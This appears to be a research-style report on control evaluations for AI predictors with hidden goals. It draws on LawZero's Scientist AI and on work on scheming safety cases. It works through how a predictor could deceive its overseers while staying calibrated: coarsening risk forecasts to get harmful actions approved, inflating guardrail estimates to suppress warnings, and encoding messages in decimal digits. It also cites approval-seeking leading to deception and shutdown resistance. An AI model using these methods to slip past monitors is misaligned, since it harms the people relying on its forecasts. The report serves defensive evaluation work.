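# Control evaluations with red-team stand-ins for AI predictors that may have hidden goals

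## Predictors, hidden goals and the idea of a control evaluation

A control evaluation tests whether the checks around an AI system would prevent serious harm even if the system were working against the people testing it. Researchers developed the idea mainly for AI agents, which write code, send messages and operate computers. This report is about control evaluations of predictors, which are AI systems that can only give probabilities for statements, sometimes with an explanation, or refuse to answer.

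A predictor takes no actions of its own, but it might still have a hidden goal, meaning a preference about what happens in the world that shapes its answers without its developers knowing. If people act on those answers, the goal can affect what happens. To test how much damage this could cause, a red team (a group that attacks a system on its developer's behalf) builds a stand-in, a predictor with a hidden goal the team has chosen, and substitutes it for the real predictor.

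### Predictors and agents

A predictor given the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" estimates the probability that it is true, say 0.05. The example comes from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*. The paper contrasts this probability with those inside an ordinary language model, which estimate how likely a piece of text is to continue in one way or another.

Scientist AI is the main current design for a pure predictor. It is a project of LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to agents. Developers would train it to explain events and attach probabilities to them, rather than to pursue a goal as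 an agent does. Its proposed uses are helping human scientists, checking the actions that AI agents propose, and assisting research on more capable AI.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's affordances (the range of things it can do), goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and intelligence. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. On their account, a classifier that learns only to match the frequencies in its data is not goal-directed, but one whose designer counts errors on one class double does have a preference. They want the Scientist AI to have high intelligence, few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

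### The Scientist AI in outline

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest description of the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It starts with the training data. Most text records what somebody said, which may be false, so a step called contextualization rewrites each claim as a record that someone made it. A web page asserting that the Earth is flat becomes a record that a certain society published that claim in a certain year. Whether the Earth is flat becomes an unobserved variable, which the predictor has to estimate from everything else in the data. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements go in as facts.

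The predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior. One starts with a prior P₀, which spreads probability over many possible causal models of the world and favours the simpler ones. One then conditions on the dataset Dₙ of n records, so that models which explain the records well gain weight. For a statement y in a context x the target is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

Nobody can compute this exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate it. A second component, the Explainer, can propose intermediate statements that bear on a question. The predictor assigns probabilities to these statements too, and the system averages over them to reach its answer. The statements also serve as an explanation that a person can read.

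Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest in the narrow sense that the prior, the model class and the data determine its answers, and no preference about the effects of an answer influences them. A predictor that is honest in this sense can still give wrong answers.

Ordinary program code, called the scaffold, surrounds the predictor and decides what to release. Its main safeguard is the guardrail, which withholds an answer when releasing it is predicted to raise the risk of harm too much. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing that number, the scaffold obtains estimates of how likely its release is to cause an outcome that the designers have marked as harmful, and how likely the same outcome is if the user gets no answer. The estimated risk on release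 is 30%, and the system withholds the answer.

The guardrail's risk estimates come from a predictor of the same kind, possibly the same one, so a hidden goal could distort both the answer and the check on it. Bengio and colleagues consider this risk, and the dangerous predictor in their analysis underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Their design is also unfinished, because they state what contextualization must achieve but give no completed algorithm for it.

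### Calibration and the Brier score

Two standard measures of forecasting quality run through the whole subject. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives probability p happen in a share p of cases:

P(event happens | forecast = p) = p, for every value p that the forecaster uses.

Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is calibrated over those ten days. So is a colleague who says 60% on five of the days, three of which are wet, and 0% on the other five, which are all dry. Ten days are far too few to judge a real forecaster, but the arithmetic is the same for ten thousand. The colleague is more useful to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but calibration alone does not measure this difference.

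The Brier score is the squared error between forecast and outcome, (p − y)², averaged over all forecasts, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The forecaster who always said 30% scores 0.21, and the colleague scores 0.12.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. If it believes the probability is q and reports p, the score it expects is

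q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the squared term is zero when p = q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 and reports 0.7 expects a score of 0.21. Reporting 0.9 raises the expected score to 0.25.

This guarantee holds only if the forecast does not affect the outcome, because the derivation treats q as fixed. It also assumes that the forecaster's only goal is a good score. A forecaster with a stake in what people do next may accept a score that is worse by 0.04 in order to report 0.9.

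### How a predictor could acquire a goal

Imitation is the most familiar route to hidden goals. People write to persuade, to bargain or to protect themselves, and as Fornasiere and colleagues point out, a system that learns from raw text picks up these patterns along with the facts. A predictor built from an ordinary language model therefore starts with both.

Developers can also give a model a goal by rewarding approval. After the first stage of training, they commonly train language models further to give answers that human raters prefer, which rewards an answer for its effect on a reader. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes possible results ranging from harmless-seeming flattery to deception and resistance to shutdown. In a predictor, the mild version would be a habit of shifting probabilities towards what the person asking hopes to hear.

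Rewarding a predictor for accuracy can also reward it for influencing events, if developers measure accuracy on events that its own answers affect. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who is asked to predict the result. The player can be sure of being right by predicting a loss and throwing the game. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of possible paths to superhuman AI, observes that a question-answering system whose only goal is to minimize future prediction error has an implicit incentive to make the world more predictable and to manipulate users into asking easier questions.

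The last route to a hidden goal doesn't require a faulty reward. Training searches for network settings that predict well, and a network might predict well by containing a process that plans and pursues a goal. Researchers call this process an inner optimizer. Its goal could agree with accurate prediction on everything the developers check but diverge from it elsewhere. This route is the most speculative of the possibilities here, and also the hardest to rule out by inspecting the training recipe.

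### Does "only predicting" remove the agency?

LawZero responds to the worry about imitation with contextualization, which means recording text as "this author wrote these words". A threat or plea in the text is then evidence about the author that the predictor has to explain, and it gives the predictor no reason to produce threats or pleas itself.

Consequence-invariant training addresses the concern about rewards by using no signal that depends on what the predictor's answers would cause in the world. Bengio and colleagues apply this rule to the training objective, the network's updates and the choice of which saved version to keep. For instance, developers are not allowed to keep whichever version proved most accurate after deployment, because that could favour a version that influences events to make its forecasts come true. They may record the effects of released answers and use them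 as data in a later training run. One predictor's forecasts could therefore slowly influence its successor's training data, but no training run would reward the predictor that exploited this.

Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with a harmful inner optimizer, because such predictors are rare. Serious harm would take many errors that fit together, and they expect few predictors at any given level of training loss to have errors arranged this way. Training contains no signal that favours those few, so it should seldom produce them. A theorem turns this argument into a bound, under assumptions about both the rarity and the training. Bengio and colleagues grant that a network could hold beliefs that never appear in its stated explanations. They also propose that red teams search for dangerous predictors, but note that such a search can only disprove the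 claim that they are rare, not prove it.

Critics doubt that predicting and acting are as distinct as this requires. In an online discussion of the 2025 proposal, the commenter raymond d returned to the chess example and considered a system trained only to classify chess moves by quality. If its outputs are labelled "moves" instead of "classifications", the system is a chess player, even though nothing inside it has changed. On this view, people can easily create an agent by accident when they connect a predictor to any regular process that turns its answers into events.

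A fair reply is that a person who always plays the highest-rated move has supplied the goal of winning. LawZero wants goals to be visible in this way, in code or procedures that people can audit. Agents should worry us because their outputs depend on how others will respond to them. An honest predictor's estimate of a move's strength doesn't depend on what the reader plans to do with it.

But this describes an honest predictor and does not show that a given network is one. In another objection, raymond d argues that several world models may fit all the data yet give different, fully consistent answers to questions the data leave open. A very capable predictor could choose among these models, and its overseers might not be able to tell. Bengio and colleagues would say that the posterior averages over such models, so there is nothing to choose. That is true of the exact posterior, but the trained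 network only approximates it. The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests, since raymond d agrees that the proposed measures push away from agency, and LawZero's researchers call agency a matter of degree. They still disagree about how much assurance the training recipe gives for a system much more capable than its overseers.

### Assuming the worst

An evaluator can make progress without settling that question. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, asked how a developer could argue that a system is safe to deploy even though it might be scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They split the risk into factors:

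P(scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(it can scheme) × P(it will scheme, given that it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, given that it schemes).

They use the formula to show where an argument for safety can apply, and do not expect anyone to fill it in with reliable numbers. They develop three main arguments.

*Scheming inability* is the argument that the system cannot scheme because it lacks the necessary understanding of its situation or the capacity to plan around its overseers. This argument weakens as predictors improve, because users will ask how people deceive and how institutions check on them, and a good predictor has to model both. A system that must answer at once, without written reasoning, may be unable to work out a scheme. But if it can do so within the network, a monitor that sees only a probability has no reasoning to read, and Balesni and colleagues regard such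 hidden reasoning as beyond current monitoring.

A *harm inability* argument allows that the system may be scheming but holds that it is too weak to do serious damage, even without safeguards. This works for a predictor that nobody relies on, because the predictor cannot act physically, use accounts or run code itself. Once a hospital, a ministry or another AI system acts on its answers, the possible damage depends on how much those decisions can do, and developers who want their predictor to be useful hope for this kind of reliance.

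*Harm control* is the argument that the safeguards would prevent the unacceptable outcome even if the system were capable of causing it and tried to. The evidence for it comes from control evaluations, in which the evaluator sets the formula's first two factors to one and tests the third. The evaluator assumes that the system has a hidden goal and lets a red team act on it as skilfully as it can, so nobody has to detect such a goal or prove its absence.

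This avoids much of the argument about what is going on inside the network, but it requires other assumptions. Balesni and colleagues require a red team that is better at subverting the safeguards than the AI system would be, and incentives that lead everyone involved to want an informative test. The safeguards also have to remain effective for as long as the system is in use. With predictors, the stand-in has to meet the requirement on the red team. If the real predictor could steer its readers more cleverly than the stand-in does, a good result is little evidence of safety.

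### Harm without a forbidden act

An AI agent that misbehaves usually takes an identifiable action, such as copying its own weights to an outside server or slipping a vulnerability into a program, and an evaluator can count how often the safeguards stop it. A predictor with a hidden goal only answers questions with numbers between 0 and 1, as an honest predictor does. If it says 0.4 when its best estimate is 0.3, it has broken no rule that a filter could enforce, and either outcome of the event is compatible with both numbers. Any harm comes about through the people or systems that use the answer.

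Demanding answers that have no influence would not solve the problem either. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) notes that people consult a predictor in order to be influenced by its answer. His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, when her investors can also see the forecast. A confident forecast attracts money and effort, while a bleak one drives them away. If announcing 0.1 makes the true probability 0.1, and announcing 0.9 makes it 0.9, then either forecast is correct once released, and both have an expected Brier score of 0.09. A predictor that preferred one outcome for the company could therefore choose the forecast that makes it more likely, without being less accurate.

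The test therefore has to include whoever reads the predictor's answers, or a credible model of that reader, and measure what the reader does, because the outputs alone are not enough for an evaluator to rely on.

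## How the evaluation is run

Balesni and colleagues describe a three-party procedure for control evaluations. A blue team explains its safeguards and argues that they would hold against a system trying to get round them. A red team names a safety property that it thinks such a system could violate, and proposes an attack and a set of tests. The blue team may object, and a judge decides whether the violation would be serious, whether the tests would reveal it and whether the attack is fair. The red team runs the tests only after the judge has ruled. If the safeguards fail, the blue team changes them and a new round begins. The developer can deploy the system once the red team has no further proposals that the judge accepts.

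The researchers who proposed this procedure say nobody has tried it much in practice. Their examples are an automated software engineer, a model that monitors the outputs of other models, and a probe that reads a network's internal activity. A brief search in December 2026 found no published control evaluation of a predictor. LawZero's research page lists none, but this is weak evidence because the page also omits the July 2026 paper on the Scientist AI.

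The procedure below is therefore partly new. It takes the teams, the judge, the advance agreement on tests and the repeated rounds from Balesni and colleagues. It takes the guardrail, the measures of risk and the comparison with constant abstention from Bengio and colleagues. For predictors, this report adds a run with an honest baseline, the inclusion of the people who read the answers, the measurement of usefulness and alarms, and a newly built stand-in for every round.

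### Fixing the terms in advance

The evaluator first writes down who questions the predictor, which decisions depend on the answers, and what the scaffold may release. For example, a hypothetical ministry has 40 old dams, all inspected on a regular schedule, and enough engineers for ten extra inspections a month. Every month it asks the predictor how likely each dam is to develop a serious fault within a year, and it sends the engineers to the ten dams with the highest probabilities. For each dam, the scaffold may release either a whole-number percentage with a short explanation or nothing. If it releases nothing, the dam stays on its regular schedule.

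A description of the evaluation should include how many digits the predictor can report in a probability, because the predictor could use the last digits to pass information to another AI system. A probability with six decimal places has about a million possible values, while whole percentages leave much less room for hidden messages.

The evaluator next sets the harm event and the pass mark. For the ministry, the harm event might be that a dam fails within the year and somebody dies. Bengio and colleagues treat the choice of event as a value judgement and leave it to the designers, and their safety argument covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors. A control evaluation need not be limited to those harms. If one false answer about one dam could kill people, the evaluator should test for that too.

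The judge should approve the harm event and the pass mark before anyone sees a result. Someone who chooses the harm event afterwards can usually find one that the stand-in happened not to cause.

### The guardrail and the risk of a whole deployment

Bengio and colleagues define risk in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the scaffold has a candidate answer q to some question. It asks the predictor Q for two probabilities of the harm event H, given the deployment context c, and takes the difference:

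Δ(q) = logit Q(H | c, release q) − logit Q(H | c, abstain).

This is the excess log-odds of a single answer. "Release q" and "abstain" are interventions on this one answer, and the rule for all other questions stays as it is. The guardrail compares the difference with a positive threshold α:

withhold the answer if Δ(q) ≥ α; otherwise release q.

The guardrail withholds an answer when the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least α compared with staying silent.

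The risk of a whole deployment is a similar difference:

a(Q) = logit Pₙ(H | the guarded predictor answers throughout) − logit Pₙ(H | the system always abstains).

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if a(Q) exceeds A_safe, a limit the designers choose. This limit can serve as the pass mark.

The per-answer rule relies on Q, the predictor's own estimates. The deployment risk uses Pₙ, the exact posterior, which nobody can compute. A control evaluation can replace Pₙ with the measured share of test runs in which the harm event happens.

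Suppose the harm event happens in 0.1% of runs under constant abstention and in 0.3% of runs with the stand-in. The excess log-odds is

ln(0.003/0.997) − ln(0.001/0.999) ≈ −5.81 + 6.91 = 1.10,

so the odds of harm have roughly tripled. If the pass mark was 0.5, the safeguards have failed.

Log-odds can mislead when the background risk is high. Tripling the odds of an event that already has a 30% chance raises its probability to about 56%, and this also counts as a log-odds increase of 1.10. Reporting the probabilities as well is safer.

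Very rare events cause a different problem. If no run under abstention ends in harm, the measured log-odds is minus infinity. Bengio and colleagues avoid infinite values by raising any probability below a small number ε to ε, and lowering any probability above 1 − ε to 1 − ε. The choice of ε can decide the result. If harm occurs in 0.3% of runs with the stand-in and in none under abstention, the excess is 3.40 with ε at 0.01% but 1.10 with ε at 0.1%. The evaluator therefore has to set ε and the pass mark together.

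### Why a limit on each answer does not bound the total

Suppose α is 0.05, so the guardrail releases answers that raise the odds of harm by up to about 5%. The ministry receives 480 answers a year. If 23 of them each add 0.049 to the log-odds of harm, the guardrail releases them all. If their effects accumulate, the total is 1.13, and the odds more than triple. With 200 such answers, a risk of 0.1% becomes about 95%.

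Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They separately assume that the total stays below A_safe even when the predictor is the exact posterior, and say that developers must check this for each deployment. One suggestion is to divide A_safe among a known number of answers. If A_safe is 0.5 and there are 480 answers, each gets about 0.001, so the guardrail would have to distinguish a harm probability of 0.1000% from one of 0.1001%. Estimates are unlikely to be that precise, and a cautious guardrail would withhold nearly everything. They also mention keeping a running account of the risk, but leave the details to future work.

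Two answers may be harmless separately but dangerous together. The guardrail can account for this only if the scaffold includes earlier questions in the context, which the design leaves optional.

A predictor with a hidden goal weakens the limit further, because it can dishonestly report an increase of 0.01 when the real increase is 0.5. Any budget based on such reports is also wrong.

### What the stand-in may do

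The stand-in receives the same questions as the real predictor and is allowed the same outputs. Its builders know the safeguards, including α, the wording of the harm questions and any monitoring of the answers. Balesni and colleagues list this knowledge among the advantages that may keep a red team ahead of the system it imitates. Giving it to the builders seems fair here anyway, because the Scientist AI has to learn to forecast the effects of releasing its own answers, and a predictor that can do this may be able to work out roughly which answers the guardrail will allow.

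Another listed advantage, that a red team can try again after a failed attack, is less reliable with predictors. Developers will usually catch an agent whose attack fails, but a slightly distorted probability that changes nobody's mind leaves no trace, so a predictor could fail many times without being caught. To learn from those failures, the Scientist AI would depend on whatever record of earlier answers the scaffold supplied, because it has no memory between questions.

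The evaluator also has to decide which model answers the harm questions during the test. Bengio and colleagues (2025) suggested that a second instance of the Scientist AI could guard the first when the stakes are high. But if both instances come from the same training, they may share a hidden goal. It is therefore preferable to run the harder test, in which the stand-in also answers the harm questions.

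The judge should still exclude attacks that the real predictor could not make. In one example from Balesni and colleagues, the red team wants to use a detector's gradients to find inputs it misses. The judge refuses because other safeguards would prevent the deployed system from doing this, but lets the red team guess repeatedly using the detector's verdicts, as a reasonable safety margin. By the same reasoning, the ministry's red team may search for percentages that pass the guardrail, but may not hide messages in decimal places that the scaffold rounds off.

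A stand-in can exert influence through four kinds of output:

- **The number:** a shaded probability, or one forecast for cases that really differ (coarsening), changes what the reader does.
- **The choice to abstain:** silence removes a warning and may change how readers treat later answers.
- **The explanation:** a selection of true statements can lead a reader somewhere that the number alone would not.
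- **The choice among several self-consistent forecasts:** as in the example of the startup, choosing the forecast helps to choose the outcome.

In LawZero's design, other components make some of these choices for the predictor. The guardrail decides whether to abstain, and the scaffold chooses among self-consistent forecasts by criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. But the predictor supplies the estimates behind both decisions. If the red team gives a stand-in the goal of keeping engineers away from a particular dam, the stand-in can exaggerate the risk of releasing a warning about that dam, and the guardrail will withhold the warning.

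*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence that an AI adviser's abstention affects whether people accept its later advice. In the experiment, 455 people made eight personal-finance decisions with an AI adviser. For one group, the adviser gave no advice on two randomly chosen tasks among the third to sixth. On the last two tasks, both groups received advice under the same rules. Among the 115 people who rated their own expertise highest, 53.3% of responses in the abstention group switched to the recommended option, compared with 38.2% in the group that always received advice. Among the other 340, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference in abstention's effect between self-rated experts and the others was statistically significant.

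The experiment gives evaluators a reason to count abstention as an output and to look for its effects on later answers. But it does not isolate the effect of silence, because the abstention group had also read that the adviser would speak only when its input was likely to help. Also, no one chose the abstentions to serve a goal.

### The readers as part of the test

Readers may come to rely on a predictor more heavily over weeks or months of use. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives a formal model of this. The share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, called reliance, changes in every round:

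next reliance = (1 − δ) × reliance + η × (1 − reliance).

Here η measures how much a message builds reliance, and δ measures how fast it fades. A message can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway, so a check on each message's immediate effect would not detect the added reliance.

Oberman works through a case in which the adviser's reward is the user's approval. Building reliance loses the adviser a little approval now and gains it more later. If a reset wipes out the reliance every 15 rounds, the best policy never builds any, because there is too little time to regain the lost approval. If the resets come every 16 rounds, the best policy does build reliance. Without resets, Oberman's formulas imply that the adviser would build reliance for 64 rounds and stop when about 47% of the user's behaviour followed the advice. After 15 rounds the figure would be only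 14%, so even an adviser that built reliance throughout a short test might do little visible damage during it.

These numbers do not apply to predictors, because Oberman's adviser recommends an action that the person either follows or ignores. The model leaves out the case where somebody uses the advice to make a different plan, which is how people commonly use a forecast. The general lesson about length still applies, so a test should last as long as the deployment, or at least until readers' reliance on the predictor has stabilized.

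Readers can be real people or simulations. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) offers a design for experiments with people. Participants receive numerical recommendations and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a city grant programme. The researchers fix both the recommendations and the outcomes beforehand, so they can score every forecast. An evaluator could record a stand-in's answers and present them in the same way. This gives good control over what people read, but recorded answers cannot adapt to readers' earlier decisions, so the stand-in should answer live in a long test.

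Experiments with people cannot include enough runs to measure a rare harm directly. At a rate of 0.1%, even 10,000 runs under abstention would produce only about ten harm events. The practical approach is probably to run smaller experiments on how people respond to shaded numbers, silences and explanations, and then fit simulated readers to those responses. If the simulated readers are harder to influence than real ones, the safeguards will look better than they are.

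### Three runs on the same questions

The evaluator runs the deployment three times, once with an honest baseline, once with the stand-in and once with a predictor that always abstains. All three runs start with the same dams, the same questions and the same kind of readers. The runs will diverge because an inspection in March can change what is worth asking in April, so the evaluator also keeps the rule for asking questions the same.

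The honest baseline should be about as accurate as the stand-in would be without its goal. Otherwise, a difference between the runs could reflect a difference in skill rather than the hidden goal. One option is to use the same model before the red team gives it a goal, provided the evaluator has reason to think it is honest. In a simulation, the evaluator knows the true probabilities and can release those as the baseline, with realistic errors added.

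The following results are invented, but show how to read the comparison.

| Run | Harm event | Excess log-odds | Serious faults found in time | Answers raising an alarm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant abstention | 0.10% | 0 | 50% | – |
| Honest baseline | 0.05% | −0.69 | 80% | 2% |
| Stand-in | 0.30% | 1.10 | 60% | 3% |

The faults column measures usefulness. Without it, a safeguard that withheld every answer would always pass, because its excess log-odds would be zero. In this example, an honest predictor raises the share of faults found in time from 50% to 80%, and the ministry would want any new safeguard to keep most of that gain.

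An alarm is any flag that the monitoring raises on an answer. The honest run measures the rate of false alarms, which is about ten a year for the ministry. The stand-in causes only about five more a year, so staff would have had little reason to suspect it.

The honest baseline also reveals damage that the comparison with abstention misses. If a stand-in only suppresses the useful warnings, the risk returns to 0.10%. Its excess log-odds is zero, so it passes, even though the ministry faces twice the risk it would face with an honest predictor. Whether this should count as a failure depends on what the ministry was promised, but the evaluator should at least report it.

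Honest predictors can also cause harm. LawZero notes that its own safety case does not cover one-off honest mistakes, and even good information can lead to worse decisions. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a decision maker who updates correctly on an AI's advice and then chooses how much further information to pay for. The advice can make a valuable check seem not worth its cost, so that the final decision is worse than it would have been without the advice. For example, a ministry that reads "3%" might cancel an inspection that would have found a crack. Even in the honest run, the evaluator should therefore record what readers went on to check as well as what they decided.

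Constant abstention is a good zero point only where doing nothing is safe. Bengio and colleagues state this assumption and say that settings where abstention is risky need a separate analysis. The assumption holds for the ministry as long as the regular inspections continue. If the ministry had cut them to pay for the predictor, abstention might carry a risk of 2%. A stand-in that produced a risk of 1% would then have an excess of −0.70 and pass easily, even if an honest predictor would have reduced the risk to 0.05%. In such cases, the stand-in should be compared with a safe fallback, such as a full inspection rota.

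The fallback may also get worse over time because, as Oberman points out, people's unassisted competence can decline with disuse. The model leaves out this effect. Engineers who have followed a predictor for two years may cope less well when it abstains than engineers who never had one, but an ordinary abstention run includes only engineers who never had one.

### Revising the safeguards and testing again

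If the stand-in exceeds the pass mark, the blue team revises the safeguards. Oberman's model suggests two possible changes, a cap on influence and frequent resets. The cap, imposed from outside the conversation, limits how much control a person can lose from then on. For the ministry, it could be a rule that engineers choose five of the ten extra inspections without seeing the forecasts. Frequent resets can remove the adviser's incentive to build reliance. Neither measure reverses the effects of decisions the adviser has already steered.

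The red team then builds a new stand-in against the revised safeguards. The old one's answers were tailored to the old safeguards, so its failure against the new ones is weak evidence that they work. For example, if the guardrail begins to track cumulative risk, a stand-in that relied on hundreds of small effects may fail, while a new one could concentrate its influence on a single dam in a single month.

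The blue team may fix only the most recent vulnerability each time. In an example from Balesni and colleagues, the blue team retrains a monitoring model after each successful attack. When the red team presents a third type of attack and the blue team again proposes retraining, the judge decides that the pattern will continue and gives the blue team a month to find a defence against the whole class of attacks. Balesni and colleagues also suggest withholding the details of successful attacks from the blue team, so that it has to look for general fixes. After deployment, the red team can continue to propose attacks, and the judge may pause or restrict the system while the teams test them.

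## Formal results: what a calibrated forecaster with a hidden goal can do

A forecaster with a hidden goal can stay perfectly calibrated, which tends to earn people's trust, and still change many of the decisions that depend on its forecasts. Economists have worked out how much it can change those decisions under certain assumptions, and they have a related theory about when it gains by staying silent.

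### An expert, a decision-maker and a test

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024; last revised October 2026) analyses a repeated game between an expert and a decision-maker. In each period, the expert knows the true probability of an event and announces a forecast, which may differ from that probability. The decision-maker then chooses an action, and both see whether the event happened. The expert cares about the action as well as the event, like a financial analyst who earns a commission when clients buy a certain asset.

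The decision-maker knows nothing about how the events arise or how the expert chooses forecasts, and has only the record to go on. For a yes-or-no event, the test after T periods amounts to checking that

Σ_f (N_f / T) × |ȳ_f − f| ≤ ε_T.

Here N_f is the number of periods in which the expert announced f, and ȳ_f is the share of those periods in which the event happened. The sum is the average gap between the expert's forecasts and the observed frequencies. The decision-maker sets the tolerated gap ε_T in advance so that it shrinks towards zero as the record grows.

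While the expert passes, the decision-maker believes each forecast and takes the action that would be best if it were true. When the expert fails, it incurs a penalty c in that period, and the decision-maker ignores its forecasts until the record passes again.

In a ten-day example from the paper, each day's weather matches the previous day's with probability 0.8. A truthful expert forecasts an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one, and passes the test. An expert who exaggerates these forecasts to 100% and 0% fails, because the weather sometimes changes. But an expert who gives vaguer forecasts of 60% and 40%, on suitably chosen days, also passes.

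### Calibration allows exactly the coarsenings

Suppose that a share λ_p of all cases has true probability p, and that the expert gives forecast f to a share g(f | p) of those cases. In the long run, the forecasts are calibrated if every f in use equals the average true probability of the cases behind it:

f = Σ_p λ_p g(f | p) p / Σ_p λ_p g(f | p).

The resulting distribution of forecasts is a *mean-preserving contraction* of the truthful one. The expert has merged different cases, which pulls the forecasts closer together without changing their average. Jain and Perchet prove that every calibrated strategy leads to such a contraction in the long run. They also prove that the expert can produce any such contraction with finitely many forecast values while failing the test in a share of periods that shrinks to zero.

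Calibration still requires the average forecast to match the overall frequency of the event, and every regularly used forecast to lie within the range of the true probabilities.

The main illustration is a financial platform that forecasts whether a market will be up or down. The market keeps its state from one day to the next with probability 0.95, so truthful forecasts of "up" are always 5% or 95%. Vague forecasts earn the platform more money because users stay on the site to look for further information, while precise forecasts improve its reputation. For suitable weights on these two interests, its best calibrated strategy is to announce 15% and 85%. When the true probability is 5%, it announces 15% eight times out of nine and 85% once out of nine, and it does the reverse when the true probability is 95%. The 15% forecast is calibrated because 8/9 × 5% + 1/9 × 95% = 15%. If only reputation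 mattered, the platform would like to announce 0% and 100%, but it could not do so regularly and stay calibrated.

### Approving risky actions

Suppose a company uses a predictor to check actions proposed by an AI agent, and approves an action if the predictor forecasts a risk of harm of at most 10%. The true risk is 2% for 60% of the actions and 30% for the other 40%. The company later learns whether each action is harmful, even if it blocked the action, perhaps by running it in an isolated copy of its systems.

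With honest forecasts, the company approves the 60 safer actions in every hundred and blocks the rest. The approved actions cause 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 harms.

Now suppose that the predictor's hidden goal is to get as many actions approved as possible. It reports 10% for all 60 safer actions and for x of the 40 risky ones. To stay calibrated, it needs

(60 × 0.02 + x × 0.30) / (60 + x) = 0.10,

which gives x = 24, or three fifths of the risky actions. It reports 30% truthfully for the remaining 16. The company now approves 84 actions, and they cause 1.2 + 7.2 = 8.4 harms, seven times as many as before. Yet harm follows exactly 10% of the forecasts of 10% and 30% of the forecasts of 30%.

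No calibrated strategy does better for this goal. The average risk over all cases is 0.132, so the average calibrated forecast must also be 0.132. If the company approves a share a of the actions, the average forecast is at most 0.10 among approved actions and at most 0.30 among the rest. Therefore 0.132 ≤ 0.10a + 0.30(1 − a), and a cannot exceed 0.84.

The result hardly depends on the forecasts being exactly at the threshold. If the company approved only actions with forecasts below 10%, and the scaffold released forecasts as whole percentages, the predictor could report 9% for the safer actions and for half of the risky ones. The company would then approve 80 actions, with 7.2 expected harms.

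A limit of 10% makes sense for a company that gains one unit from a harmless action and loses nine from a harmful one. With honest forecasts, it gains 58.8 − 10.8 = 48 units per hundred cases. With the coarsened forecasts, it gains 75.6 − 75.6 = 0 units. The company would do equally well by blocking every action, so the hidden goal has removed the predictor's whole value.

The expected Brier score worsens from 0.0958 to 0.1092, but this is suspicious only to somebody who knows that an honest predictor would have scored 0.0958. If 84% of the actions really had a risk of 10% and 16% had a risk of 30%, an honest predictor would score 0.1092 and produce the same kind of record. The company would conclude that its actions are hard to predict. Even if it knew the honest score, it would need about 1,200 cases before the gap reached two standard errors. A control evaluation can do better by comparing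 the stand-in with an honest baseline on the same cases.

The problem gets worse as the predictor knows more. In the following table, the average risk is always 13.2%, and only the predictor's knowledge varies. All figures are per hundred proposed actions, and the hidden goal is always to maximize approvals.

| What the predictor knows | Approved, honest | Harms, honest | Approved, hidden goal | Harms, hidden goal |
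|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Only the average risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Which actions have a 2% risk and which 30% | 60 | 1.2 | 84 | 8.4 |
| Which actions would cause harm | 86.8 | 0 | 96.4 | 9.6 |

A predictor that knows only the average has nothing to merge, while one that knows every outcome could get all the harmless actions approved and hide 9.6 harmful ones among them. Similarly, Jain and Perchet find that a forecaster that knows nothing about the process can still pass a calibration test, but that knowledge of the process lets it gain more from strategic forecasting. The stand-in should therefore be at least as accurate as the real predictor.

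### The link with Bayesian persuasion

The same arithmetic appears in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), in which a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run and must report its full result. A perfectly revealing investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

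The judge knows exactly how the investigation works. Bayes's rule requires only that her beliefs after the investigation average out to 30%, and the prosecutor can choose how they spread around that average. This is possible because the prosecutor *commits* to the investigation in advance and cannot alter or hide what it finds.

The expert in the forecasting game has made no such commitment. Jain and Perchet's main theorem shows that the calibration test has the same effect. Let û(f) be the expert's expected payoff when the decision-maker responds to f and f is correct. The theorem says that the expert's highest long-run average payoff is

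max over Q of E_Q[û(f)],

where Q ranges over all mean-preserving contractions of the truthful forecasts. This is also the value of a persuasion problem in which the expert commits to a rule for turning true probabilities into messages.

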